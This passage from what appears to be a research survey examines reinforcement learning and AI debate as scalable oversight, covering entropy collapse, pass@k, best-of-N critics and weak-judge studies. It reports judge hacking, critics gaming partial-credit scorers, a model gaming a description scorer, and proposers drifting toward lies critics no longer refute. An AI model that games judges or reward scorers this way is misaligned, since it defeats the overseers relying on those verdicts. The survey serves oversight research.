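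Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. Some problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but pass@256 still fell because the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. They explain this loss with the pass@k formula. If one of eight sampled answers is correct, the success rate is probably around 1/8, and pass@256 is then already almost exactly 1. Further updates on that problem can't raise pass@256, and only concentrate the model on the solutions it already favours. In one run, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised accuracy from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

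Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight answers had failed. A model learns nothing from those under standard GRPO, so they used an update that pushes the model away from the failed answers. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on two hard benchmarks. They also tested a refined version of the method that gives a little weight to problems with one or a few successes. Across their four benchmarks, its pass@256 matched the base model's on one, beat it by only 0.4 and 0.2 points on two, and rose from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, a gain of three problems out of 30. The method was also somewhat less accurate than ordinary training.

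Such methods may work largely by preserving abilities the base model already has. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that most of its own method's advantage came from not losing problems the base model could solve, and names distillation, search and rewards for the reasoning process among the ways to go further. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a small amount of distillation. In each of three rounds, they found the problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then continued ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 ended an average of 9.8 points above the base model's, while ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. Because the teacher supplied solutions that the model rarely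 or never found, this result supports Yue and colleagues' view of distillation more than it contradicts their view of reinforcement learning.

### How a rare output becomes common

Reinforcement learning can make an output likely even if the base model would almost never write it. The probability of a long argument is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If an argument has 20 steps and the model takes each correctly half the time, it completes the argument about once in a million attempts. At 70% per step it does so once in 1,250 attempts, at 80% once in 87, and at 90% once in eight. Raising each step from 50% to 90% therefore makes the whole argument more than 100,000 times as likely. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls the low initial probability of completing every step the "Multiplicative Barrier" and argues that models get past it by improving steps they can already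 take.

This works only if the steps earn reward before the model has ever completed the argument. In the worked example, the refutation takes three turns, and the critic starts with a 5% chance of producing each one. With one verdict for the whole debate, raising every turn to 50% took about 3,100 units of time. If training instead rewards the opening question by itself, then the first two turns together, then all three, each stage takes 50 to 55 units to bring its turn to 95%. The critic then completes the whole refutation in 86% of debates after fewer than 160 units.

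Sun and colleagues produced the clearest example of this in a real language model. They turned an old computer game about building robot-sorting factories into a programming language that no model could have seen before. A model with four billion parameters failed every puzzle of one type, with 128 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only fully correct programs made no progress. When they then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed, that score stopped improving after about 100 steps, and fewer than one program in 10,000 was fully correct.

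At that point they switched back to rewarding only full solutions. For about 450 steps the success rate stayed below 1%, and then it jumped to nearly 100%. Each step sampled 768 programs, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would have given the model a correct program to learn from about every 13 steps. All the puzzles called for the same kind of strategy, so a success on one could help with the rest. Partial credit made the solution common enough for the model to learn it from the ordinary reward, but did not teach the solution itself.

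The same method failed on a harder type of puzzle, where partial credit rose a little but no program ever passed every test. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they were the right kind. Training on puzzles about matching colour patterns led to near-complete success on the target puzzles, which also involved finding patterns, but training on equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as digits of a number did not.

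Other experiments give mixed results on whether a model can combine steps it learned separately. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls, each with one complication such as gravity or a moving container. It then handled unseen pairs of complications 60% to 70% of the time, up from almost never. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked mathematics problems raised a small model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%. But *OMEGA* (2025) found that training on common divisors and polynomial roots separately brought no improvement on problems that combined them. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining parts of a program mostly means joining modules, while combining mathematical skills may require a new idea.

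*Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of three to five small algebra problems. Reinforcement learning helped a great deal if the model had already seen worked examples of two-part chains, and not at all if it had seen only the separate parts. The paper notes that this conflicts with an earlier result by Yuan and colleagues, whose models learned to combine text-editing operations they already knew. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used the same operations and also found large gains from reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final text. How much combining a model must have seen beforehand probably varies with the task.

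### A critic that learns from verdicts

Some of this applies to a critic on any topic because it follows from the update rule. A group of critiques with equal rewards gives no training signal. The probability of a long refutation is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so rewarding those steps makes the whole refutation more likely. A critic will probably also lose some refutations that its base model could occasionally write, since this loss appeared in three subject areas and with several algorithms, but those experiments involved no debates.

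Sharpening also clearly helps in debate, because a refutation that debaters rarely make does little to deter lying. The evidence from mathematics is encouraging on this point, since accuracy rose in nearly every experiment.

But the losses could do more harm in debate than in mathematics, because a proposer moves towards the lies that its critic no longer refutes, while a mathematics test stays the same when a model forgets how to solve four of its problems. A fall of a few points in average coverage could therefore lead to a much larger share of successful lies. This is a conjecture, though KataGo's attackers won in much the same way.

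A judge's verdict is also a much less exact reward than a checked answer. Suppose the critic writes the refutation once in 10,000 debates, and the judge wrongly sides with a useless objection once in 100. Then the critic wins about 100 debates through the judge's mistakes for every one it wins with the refutation. If the mistakes are spread evenly over all useless objections, they mostly cancel out, and training still makes the refutation more likely on average. If the judge tends to accept one useless objection more than the others, the critic will probably learn that objection first, as it learned the weaker objection first in the worked example.

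Partial credit is also harder to give in debate than in programming. Tests can measure how much of a program works, even if it passes only half of them. A critic that completes only the first turn of a three-turn refutation loses the debate. A developer could ask the judge to score how far each critique weakened the answer, but the critic could then learn to game the scoring. Yang saw this in a small experiment that rewarded a model for describing the physical situation in a problem before solving it. The model learned to game the scorer, and he could not measure whether the descriptions helped. Scoring partial refutations would also reward minor objections to true answers.

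Training on easier lies is a safer way to provide intermediate reward. When a single question can expose the lie, a critic that asks it wins the debate and gets full credit from the ordinary verdict for a step that a harder refutation also needs. It is uncertain whether the critic would then combine several such steps, because results on combining skills are mixed. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks improves the separate skills more than training on the separate skills improves combined tasks. A developer might therefore do better to include complete refutations of two or three steps than to train each kind of question alone.

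The largest difference between these experiments and debate is that a debater has an opponent. Sun and colleagues' model trained on the same puzzles for hundreds of steps with almost no success before it improved. In Yang's experiment, training repeatedly on 60 hard problems raised the success rate on them from 10% to 28% but did not raise it on 293 other hard problems. Both results suggest that a model may need to return to the same hard cases many times. In debate, however, the proposer moves away from a lie once the critic starts to refute it, perhaps before the refutation has become reliable.

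The proposer also stops telling easy lies before harder ones, so the critic misses the practice it would have had in the steps of a harder refutation. An archive of old lies would preserve that practice, but it would help only against lies whose refutations share steps with those in the archive, just as the pattern-matching puzzles helped Sun and colleagues' model and the number puzzles did not.

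## Loss of variety as reinforcement learning proceeds

A model's outputs usually become less varied as training goes on, and this drop in variety may be an early sign that a critic is losing some of its base model's rare refutations. The standard measure of variety is entropy, which describes how widely a model spreads its next-word choices. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracked entropy in 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters during training on mathematics and programming problems. Without a countermeasure, entropy dropped sharply at the start of training and kept falling towards zero.

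### How entropy works and why it falls

If a model gives the possible next tokens probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy at that point in the text is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

The figure for the whole model is the average of H over the tokens it writes on a set of questions. Raising e to the power H gives an effective number of options. For a critic choosing between four objections, this works out as follows:

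| Chances of the four objections | Entropy | Effective number of options |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.94 | 2.6 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.17 | 1.2 |

Small differences in entropy per token add up over a long text. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and the agent stopped exploring. Over 100 tokens, that drop in average entropy reduces variety from the equivalent of an even choice among about 146 million texts to an even choice among about 1,100.

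Cui and colleagues derive how one update changes entropy when each option has its own logit:

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\ln\pi(a),\;\pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

Here η is the learning rate, π(a) is the probability of option a, and A(a) is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward. Entropy falls when the likely options score above average. The critic in the second row of the table is an example, with a learning rate of 1 and exact gradients. If its 70% objection always wins and the others always lose, one update raises that objection's probability to 76% and lowers entropy from 0.94 to 0.83. If only one of the 10% objections wins, its probability rises to 11% and entropy rises to 0.98. Entropy falls in this case too once the winning objection dominates, so low entropy can also mean that a critic has learned the right answer.

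Cui and colleagues measured the covariance in one run, and it stayed positive throughout training. It was larger on easy problems, where the model's likely answers tended to be right, than on hard ones. A critic would therefore probably lose the most variety on the lies it already refutes well.

Entropy can also change when the rewards carry no information. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* finds that, in a toy case with random rewards, the usual limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability lowers entropy, while the limit on how far it can reduce one raises entropy. A judge who ruled at random could therefore make a critic more or less varied without teaching it anything. *EntroPIC* (2025) proves that learning from successful outputs lowers entropy and learning from failures raises it. Consistent with this, Jin, Gao and colleagues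 (2025) found in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* that tokens with a positive advantage cause most of the entropy collapse.

### Does falling entropy set a ceiling?

Cui and colleagues' models made most of their progress while entropy was falling fastest. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps brought 73% of the loss of entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. Across their runs, a simple curve related accuracy R to entropy:

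$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The constants a and b depend on the model and its training data. Accuracy rises in proportion to the drop in e^H, the effective number of options. When entropy reaches zero, R equals b − a and can rise no further. With made-up constants a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, lowering entropy from 0.6 to 0.2 raises accuracy from 24% to 36%, and lowering it the rest of the way to zero raises accuracy only to 40%.

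Cui and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of each Qwen2.5 model and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200, with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three different reinforcement learning algorithms gave the same curve. Cui and colleagues conclude that a ceiling exists if entropy runs out, which partly supports Yue and colleagues' view that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. But Cui and colleagues attribute the ceiling to the loss of entropy, not to reinforcement learning itself.

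The fit doesn't prove that a model has to give up variety to become more accurate, because two quantities that level off together will often fit a smooth curve. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that other work with different models or data sources found different patterns. Jin and colleagues tested the point more directly by training a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept improving and ended higher than in a run without the bonus.

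They also measured the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy during training, which would be close to −1 on every test if Cui and colleagues' curve held everywhere. It was −0.89 on a programming test, but between −0.15 and 0.42 on five mathematics tests. Pass@64, the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts, correlated positively with entropy on all five mathematics tests, from 0.13 to 0.59. Pass@64 is the better guide for debate, because training can reinforce a refutation that the critic finds only occasionally.

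Training several times on the same batch of answers, with the usual limits on updates, made entropy fall faster. Reward on the training problems rose, but average accuracy on the mathematics tests improved by less than one point and pass@64 fell. Debates take more computation to generate than single answers, so a developer would be tempted to reuse them in this way.

### Remedies, and bonuses that mostly add noise

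Cui and colleagues noticed that a few tokens account for most of the collapse. At the first training step, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, against 0.003 for all tokens. One of their remedies, Clip-Cov, leaves a small random sample of such tokens out of the update. The other, KL-Cov, penalises changes to the probabilities of the highest-covariance tokens. Both affect no more than about one token in 500. They compared these methods with ordinary GRPO and with a version that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster:

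| Training method | 7B model, average of seven tests | 32B model, average of seven tests | 32B model, AIME 2025 | 32B model, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% | 16.2% | 84.2% |
| GRPO with a higher upper limit | 38.8% | 47.2% | 22.3% | 77.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% | 22.7% | 87.0% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% | 30.8% | 84.6% |

The larger model gained most on the hardest tests, but KL-Cov's 14.6-point gain on the AIME amounts to only about four problems. KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than GRPO did, but Cui and colleagues saw no general relation between accuracy and the entropy level they set. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that Cui and colleagues' covariance estimate rests on an unreasonable assumption, and that their remedy can hold back tokens that help a model explore.

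The traditional remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds a multiple α of the entropy to the training objective. Cui and colleagues found that values of α up to 0.001 did little and 0.01 made entropy explode. At 0.005 entropy was stable, but the model was no more accurate. *Magistral* (2025) reports that with the same α, a three-billion-parameter model's entropy fell on mathematics data and rose excessively on a mix of mathematics and code.

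A simplified critic shows why the bonus is so hard to tune. Suppose one critique earns a reward of 1, N useless ones earn 0, and the bonus applies to the choice between whole critiques. The best strategy under the combined objective writes the refutation with probability

$$\pi^*=\frac{e^{1/\alpha}}{e^{1/\alpha}+N}$$

With α = 0.1 and three useless critiques, the optimal policy under the entropy bonus gives the useful critique a probability of 99.99%. With a million useless critiques, that probability falls to 2.2%, because the bonus rewards spreading probability over all of them. Halving α to 0.05 brings it back to 99.8%. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) gives a similar explanation, that language models have an enormous number of possible responses, few of which are best. It proposes measuring entropy over a smaller set of tokens and adjusting the bonus automatically during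 training.

Whether a bonus helps also depends on the task. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a bonus improved results on Countdown, a number puzzle, but worsened them on MATH-500. The paper suggests that variety helps when a problem has many correct solutions. A lie with a single refutation, like the one about the library version, is more like MATH-500. Too much entropy also hurts learning because the randomness drowns out the reward signal, as *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) points out.

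### Variety of wording and variety of argument

A critic can phrase its critiques in many ways and still always raise the same objection. If each critique makes exactly one objection, its entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(\text{critique})=H(\text{objection})+H(\text{wording}\mid\text{objection})$$

Suppose one critic always complains about variable names, in 1,000 equally likely wordings, while another chooses evenly between four objections and words each one in only one way. The first critic's entropy is 6.9 nats and the second's is 1.4. An entropy bonus would therefore be larger for the first critic, though only the second ever raises anything other than variable names.

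Average entropy can also barely change when a critic stops using all but one of its objections. Suppose a critique is 200 tokens long and the critic chooses between four equally likely objections in a single early token. That choice adds 1.39 to the total entropy, or 0.007 per token. If the critic settled on one objection, the average would fall by only that amount, far less than the fall of 0.118 in *What Broke & Why*.

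Entropy per token still carries some information about reasoning. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that words linking steps of an argument, such as "because" and "however", tend to have high entropy, and that rare solutions also coincide with higher entropy. But to learn whether a critic has stopped raising some objections, a developer would do better to count the objections.

One way to do this is to fix an answer, draw many critiques of it and group them by the step of the answer that they attack. With 64 critiques of the broken pull request, the counts might look like this:

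| What the critique attacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No particular step | 20 | 58 |
| How the function reads its input | 16 | 4 |
| The trace of the calculation | 12 | 2 |
| The value returned | 12 | 0 |
| The cited documentation | 4 | 0 |

In these invented figures, the effective number of groups falls from 4.5 to 1.4, and the critic no longer attacks the step that contains the error. However, a critic that attacked the documentation 4.6% of the time would produce no such attack in 64 critiques about one time in 20. The grouping is also coarse, since it counts "the documentation is for another version" and "the author misquotes the documentation" as the same because both attack the same step. A language model could sort the critiques, but people would need to check a sample of its labels.

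Falling variety on one answer isn't always bad, because a good critic should settle on the flaw that the answer actually has. Comparing many answers separates this from a real loss. Here critiques need labels for the kind of flaw they allege, since step 3 of one answer has nothing to do with step 3 of another. If four kinds of flaw are equally common and each answer has one, the effective number of objections would be:

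| Critic | On one answer | Across all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the flaw that the answer has | 1 | 4 |
| Always raises the same objection | 1 | 1 |
| Picks an objection at random | 4 | 4 |

Distinguishing a critic that always raises the same objection from one that finds every flaw requires comparing their critiques across more than one answer.

Some training methods already use measures of variety that go beyond wording. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses semantic entropy, which measures spread over meanings, but only to order training questions from low to high entropy. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes methods that favour rarely seen answers. In debate, rewarding rarity would also encourage objections that are rare because they are irrelevant, so this reward would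 have to be small relative to the reward from the judge's verdict.

### Whether debaters narrow faster than solvers

Debaters may lose variety faster than models that only solve problems. This is a conjecture, but there are two reasons to expect it.

Both debaters often share weights, so training one role changes the other. Jin and colleagues found that training on mathematics lowered entropy on other kinds of question too, though by less. They also found that less varied training data usually made entropy fall further. In debate, the critic trains on the proposer's answers. If those answers become more alike, the critic sees fewer kinds of error, which may make its own output less varied. Accuracy might not reveal this loss of variety, since a model that Jin and colleagues trained on about 600 problems did about as well as one trained on 17,000.

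The second is that one style of critique can win on almost every question, whereas no single answer solves every mathematics problem. As in Mei and colleagues' three-option example, a common objection that often wins can crowd out a rarer refutation that wins even more often. A generic critique is also trained on every question. Suppose a critic trains on 1,000 false answers, with one logit for the generic critique and a separate logit for each answer's own refutation. One pass over the answers then updates the generic logit 1,000 times and each refutation's logit once. The gap would be smaller for refutations of a general kind, such as version checks, because they share some training. Qwen debaters trained on competition mathematics did drift towards harsh, generic critiques.

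In a related set-up, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026, *Consistency Is Not Validity*) had a model with about four billion parameters write eight arguments about a moral dilemma, all from the same assigned ethical framework, such as utilitarianism. The model then compared the arguments in pairs, and its preferences were the reward. Similarity among the eight arguments fell by 10% to 12% under every framework between the first and second pass over the dilemmas, so variety rose by this measure. The answers also grew from 780 to 1,078 words, which may have affected the result. The study didn't measure entropy or count distinct arguments.

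A single style nevertheless spread across all five frameworks. "Must" and "should" became much more common, "because" became less common, and 86% of the stylistic features moved in the same direction under every framework. Under four of the frameworks, the share of framework language that matched the assigned framework fell by 10% to 15%. This would fit a style that the judge favours everywhere displacing more specific arguments, though the judge was comparing arguments that no opponent had answered.

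The reward also failed to stop a change that all eight arguments in a group shared. It penalised an argument for being longer than others in its group, but the whole group grew longer together. Similarly, if a critic's eight critiques all raise the same objection, a group-relative reward gives no signal that they have become less varied. Training also affected the model's judging, because the same weights produced both arguments and judgments. Although only the arguments were rewarded, the model as a judge left 47% of a set of human-written argument pairs undecided after training, up from 34% before.

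An opponent could also slow the loss of variety. If a critic always makes the same complaint, the proposer can learn to answer it, and the critic should stop winning with it. Other objections then become worth making, just as checking became worthwhile in the lying game once lies were common. This depends on the proposer finding a good reply and the judge giving it weight. A developer could test this conjecture by training one copy of a base model to solve a set of problems and another to debate them, then comparing how many distinct solutions and objections each still produces at the same stage of training.

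## Best-of-N debaters: searching for critiques without training

A developer can look for missing objections without training the critic. The simplest way is best-of-N, which means drawing N outputs from a model and keeping the one that scores highest. The weights don't change, so the critic can't lose variety or existing skills, and the search can only find objections it could already write. Researchers first used best-of-N to make debaters more persuasive, and later as a lower-compute substitute for debate training.

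### More persuasive debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debates about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a model read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story and saw only the arguments, with a mark on each quotation that matched the text. The strongest debaters generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one rated highest by another model, which was prompted to predict the judge's preference. With these debaters, language-model judges picked the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%. Judges who saw no arguments were right 48% and 60% of the time, respectively.

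Khan and colleagues also compared 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection. Debaters that won more often led judges to the right answer more often, because selection helped the side defending the truth more than the side defending the false answer. In consultancy, where a single model argues for an assigned answer with no opponent, selection helped most when the model was defending a false answer, and judges became less accurate.

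Persuasiveness stopped rising beyond best-of-16, but the best-of-32 debater sampled at a higher temperature, which may have hurt its arguments. Human judges' mistakes usually came from a weak argument by the debater defending the truth, often because it had chosen poor quotations. Sixteen samples were evidently not always enough to produce a good argument, even though the debater could read the story.

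In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran debates on nine sets of questions, covering topics such as mathematics, logic and images. In most sets, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The researchers sampled four versions of each argument and had the debater model pick the most persuasive. This raised the debaters' Elo ratings but did not make judges significantly more accurate. Across different models, stronger debaters led to more accurate judges, though the effect was small. Kenton and colleagues call the best-of-4 result "a mildly negative sign" for debate as a training method, since researchers use best-of-N as a proxy for training.

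Three differences between the two studies could explain the gap. Sampling four arguments explores fewer possibilities than sampling 16. A debater choosing among its own arguments will pass over a good one if it doesn't recognise how persuasive the argument is. A judge who can read the whole question depends less on what the debaters tell it.

### A tree of solutions, critiques and rebuttals

Both studies tested whether a judge picks the right one of two given answers. The research group Arcadia Alignment instead tested whether pressure to win debates improves the proposer's own answers, which is the purpose of training. A judge that is wrong fairly often can still improve the proposer if its verdicts favour correct answers on average.

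For each question, the team drew 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, read each debate and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct. The team used its probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the proposer's chance of winning.

The calculation then works backwards through this tree. The proposer favours the highest-scoring rebuttals to each critique. For each solution, the critic favours the critiques that leave the proposer the lowest chance of winning. The proposer then favours the solutions with the highest expected chance of winning against that critic. The result is the probability that the selected solution is correct, where known tests or answers determine correctness.

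"Favours" has an exact meaning here. Best-of-n draws n items at random from a pool of N, putting each one back, and keeps the best. Number the items by rank, with N for the best. The best draw has rank k or lower if all n draws do, which happens with probability (k/N)ⁿ. To get the probability that it has rank exactly k, subtract the probability that every draw ranks below k:

$$P(\text{rank }k)=\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

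For the best of 50 items at n = 10, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Other values show how quickly the choice concentrates:

| n | Best item of 50 | One of the best five | One of the worst 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 4% | 19% | 25% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 33% | 88% | almost 0 |

Because the formula uses only the ranks, the team could vary N for each player without generating more text. A developer can therefore strengthen the critic without strengthening the proposer, or vice versa, which is difficult in training when both share weights.

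The broken pull request shows how the critic's search can change the proposer's choice. Suppose that 49 of the 50 critiques of the broken code leave the author an 80% chance of winning, and one, which points out the library version, leaves 5%. A correct version of the code keeps a 70% chance whatever the critic writes. With n = 1, the critic chooses at random and the broken code is worth 0.785, so the proposer prefers it. With a best-of-10 critic, the broken code is worth

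$$0.817\times0.80+0.183\times0.05\approx0.66$$

and the correct code now ranks higher. The change comes at n = 8. If none of the 50 critiques mentions the library version, the broken code stays at 0.80 for every n.

### Adding a critic helped, but optimising it did not

Arcadia Alignment tested 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles about coloured grids) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check). The team chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 got right between 5% and 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement. Generating the debates took more than 52,000 model calls and cost about $500 per question, while judging them cost about $3.

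With no critic, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the grid puzzles. On the programming problems, the proposer won more often but its accuracy fell, which is judge hacking. Adding a critic that wrote its critiques from a prompt, with no selection among them, raised accuracy on the whole, lowered the proposer's win rate on programming and Lean, and reduced judge hacking.

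Optimising that critic made almost no further difference to proposer accuracy, which was nearly the same with a best-of-10 critic as with an unselected one in all three domains. Optimising the rebuttals also added almost nothing once the debate had a rebuttal round. The results were similar with other debaters and judges, and on 30 randomly chosen questions that Sonnet 4.6 sometimes got wrong.

A rebuttal round improved accuracy on programming and grid puzzles, but on Lean it lowered accuracy and raised the proposer's win rate. Letting the proposer think for as many tokens as the longest debate helped less than debate did on programming and grid puzzles, but more on Lean. On Lean, the judge has to predict whether a proof will pass the checker without running it. A confident defence may make this harder, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

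The null result on optimising the critic is weak evidence that better critics don't matter. Arcadia Alignment gives three reasons why the experiment could miss a small effect. If the proposer chooses between only a few solutions, they may all be wrong, which no critic can fix. If the critic searches only a little, the values of the solutions barely change, so their ranking barely changes. If it searches hard, the estimates of those values depend on a few critiques and become noisy. At n = 10, the weights from the rank formula make an average over 50 critiques about as noisy as a plain average over 9.5. On programming problems with rebuttals, optimising the critic seemed to help slightly, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell.

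The n = 1 baseline was also stronger than a single critique, because it averaged the judge's scores over all 50 critiques of a solution. A follow-up analysis posted under the original report found that averaging over more critiques improved accuracy a great deal, while using the same number to find the harshest one added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. Much of the gain from a larger sample therefore came from a steadier score rather than a better objection.

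Optimising the critic helped on five of the ten programming problems because some critiques included a specific input on which the program failed. On one problem where the critics could not compute such an input, optimising the critic made the proposer less accurate. When no critique contains a real counterexample, selecting the harshest one probably lowers the scores of correct programs about as much as those of wrong ones.

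One of the winning counterexamples contains an error. The problem asks how many random steps a walker needs on average to visit every point of a star-shaped network, and the proposer's program used a wrong formula. Two critiques tested the formula on a network with two arms of length one. The weaker critique computed 6, which matched the formula, so it missed the flaw, and the judge gave the proposer a 59% chance of winning. The stronger critique computed 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong, which cut the proposer's chance to zero. The correct answer is 5, because the walker takes one step to reach the first end and four more on average to reach the other. The program is wrong on that input, but the critique that the search selected won with a false calculation. Best-of-N selects critiques that the judge believes, and reading them is the only way to learn how many are refutations.

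The team also turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money. Critics often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them as they worked through the details before finding a real one. By then, the judge had reason to distrust them. A critic with a private scratchpad could discard the false starts before writing its critique. Private reasoning is in effect a search within a single output, and it may find a refutation that 50 critiques written without it miss.

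### When one critique is enough

Untrained critics help some judges much more than others. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model answer 976 programming problems and 120 harder grid puzzles. A critic using the same model agreed or disagreed with each answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones. Compared with consultancy, where the proposer defends its answer unopposed, debate improved scores in three of the five debater-judge pairs and made no difference in the other two.

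In the pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. These judges did their own checking in at least 91% of the debates that Elasky and colleagues reviewed. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. One of these judges, the small gpt-oss model, did its own checking 67–82% of the time without a critic but only 16–31% of the time with one, because it mostly summarised the critique instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues treat these conditions for debate to help as a hypothesis, since they have only five pairs.

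They later added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). The table gives the judges' macro-F1 (1 is perfect) for all eight combinations.

| Problems | Debater and judge | Judge sees the answer only | Proposer defends it | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
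| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight as gains for debate over consultancy. One of the five, gpt-oss on mathematics, depends on the choice of baseline. The proposer's unopposed defence misled that judge, so debate looks better than consultancy but no better than showing the judge only the answer. Compared with that answer-only baseline, one critique adds 7 to 19 points in four rows and changes the score by less than 3 points in the others.

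In all four of those rows, the rest of the debate after the first critique adds almost nothing. This agrees with Arcadia Alignment's finding that a prompted critic gives most of the benefit. Both experiments used tasks where a capable model can often find the flaw in one attempt, so neither tests exploration much. A critic that misses the flaw usually agrees with the answer instead of inventing an objection, and some judges then follow it. On the programming problems, the judge with the larger Qwen debater had a recall of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong, though the critic is probably wrong more often on harder problems.

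A commenter on the post objected that if the critic is free to agree, the set-up is a grader with extra steps, not an adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accept that their version is not adversarial and say they also want to test a zero-sum version under training. This matters for exploration because a critic with no reason to disagree has less reason to keep looking for a flaw after its first check finds none.

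People and language models may use critiques differently. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known topics in science and technology, with no selection among arguments. Human judges were right 41% of the time before reading a debate and 58% after. Reading a single model's case for an assigned answer did not help them. Results for language-model judges were mixed. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. A search that selects critiques by a model's verdicts may therefore miss ones that would convince a person.

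### What a sample of 50 can miss

When a best-of-N critic finds a refutation that a single critique usually lacks, more search from the same weights helps, and what it found is a lower bound on what further search could find. When best-of-N finds no improvement, the refutation may already appear in most critiques, the judge may not reward it, or it may be too rare to appear in the pool.

Rarity limits the method in a simple way. If a refutation beats every other critique and appears with probability p, a best-of-n critic uses it with probability

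$$1-(1-p)^n\le np$$

Best-of-10 therefore makes a refutation at most ten times as likely. At p = 0.1 the critic uses it 65% of the time, but at p = 0.0001 only 0.1% of the time. Giving the critic even odds of finding a 1-in-10,000 refutation takes an n of about 6,900. Increasing n in the rank formula eventually stops helping, because the formula only reweights the 50 critiques already in the pool. At p = 0.01, a pool of 50 lacks the refutation 61% of the time.

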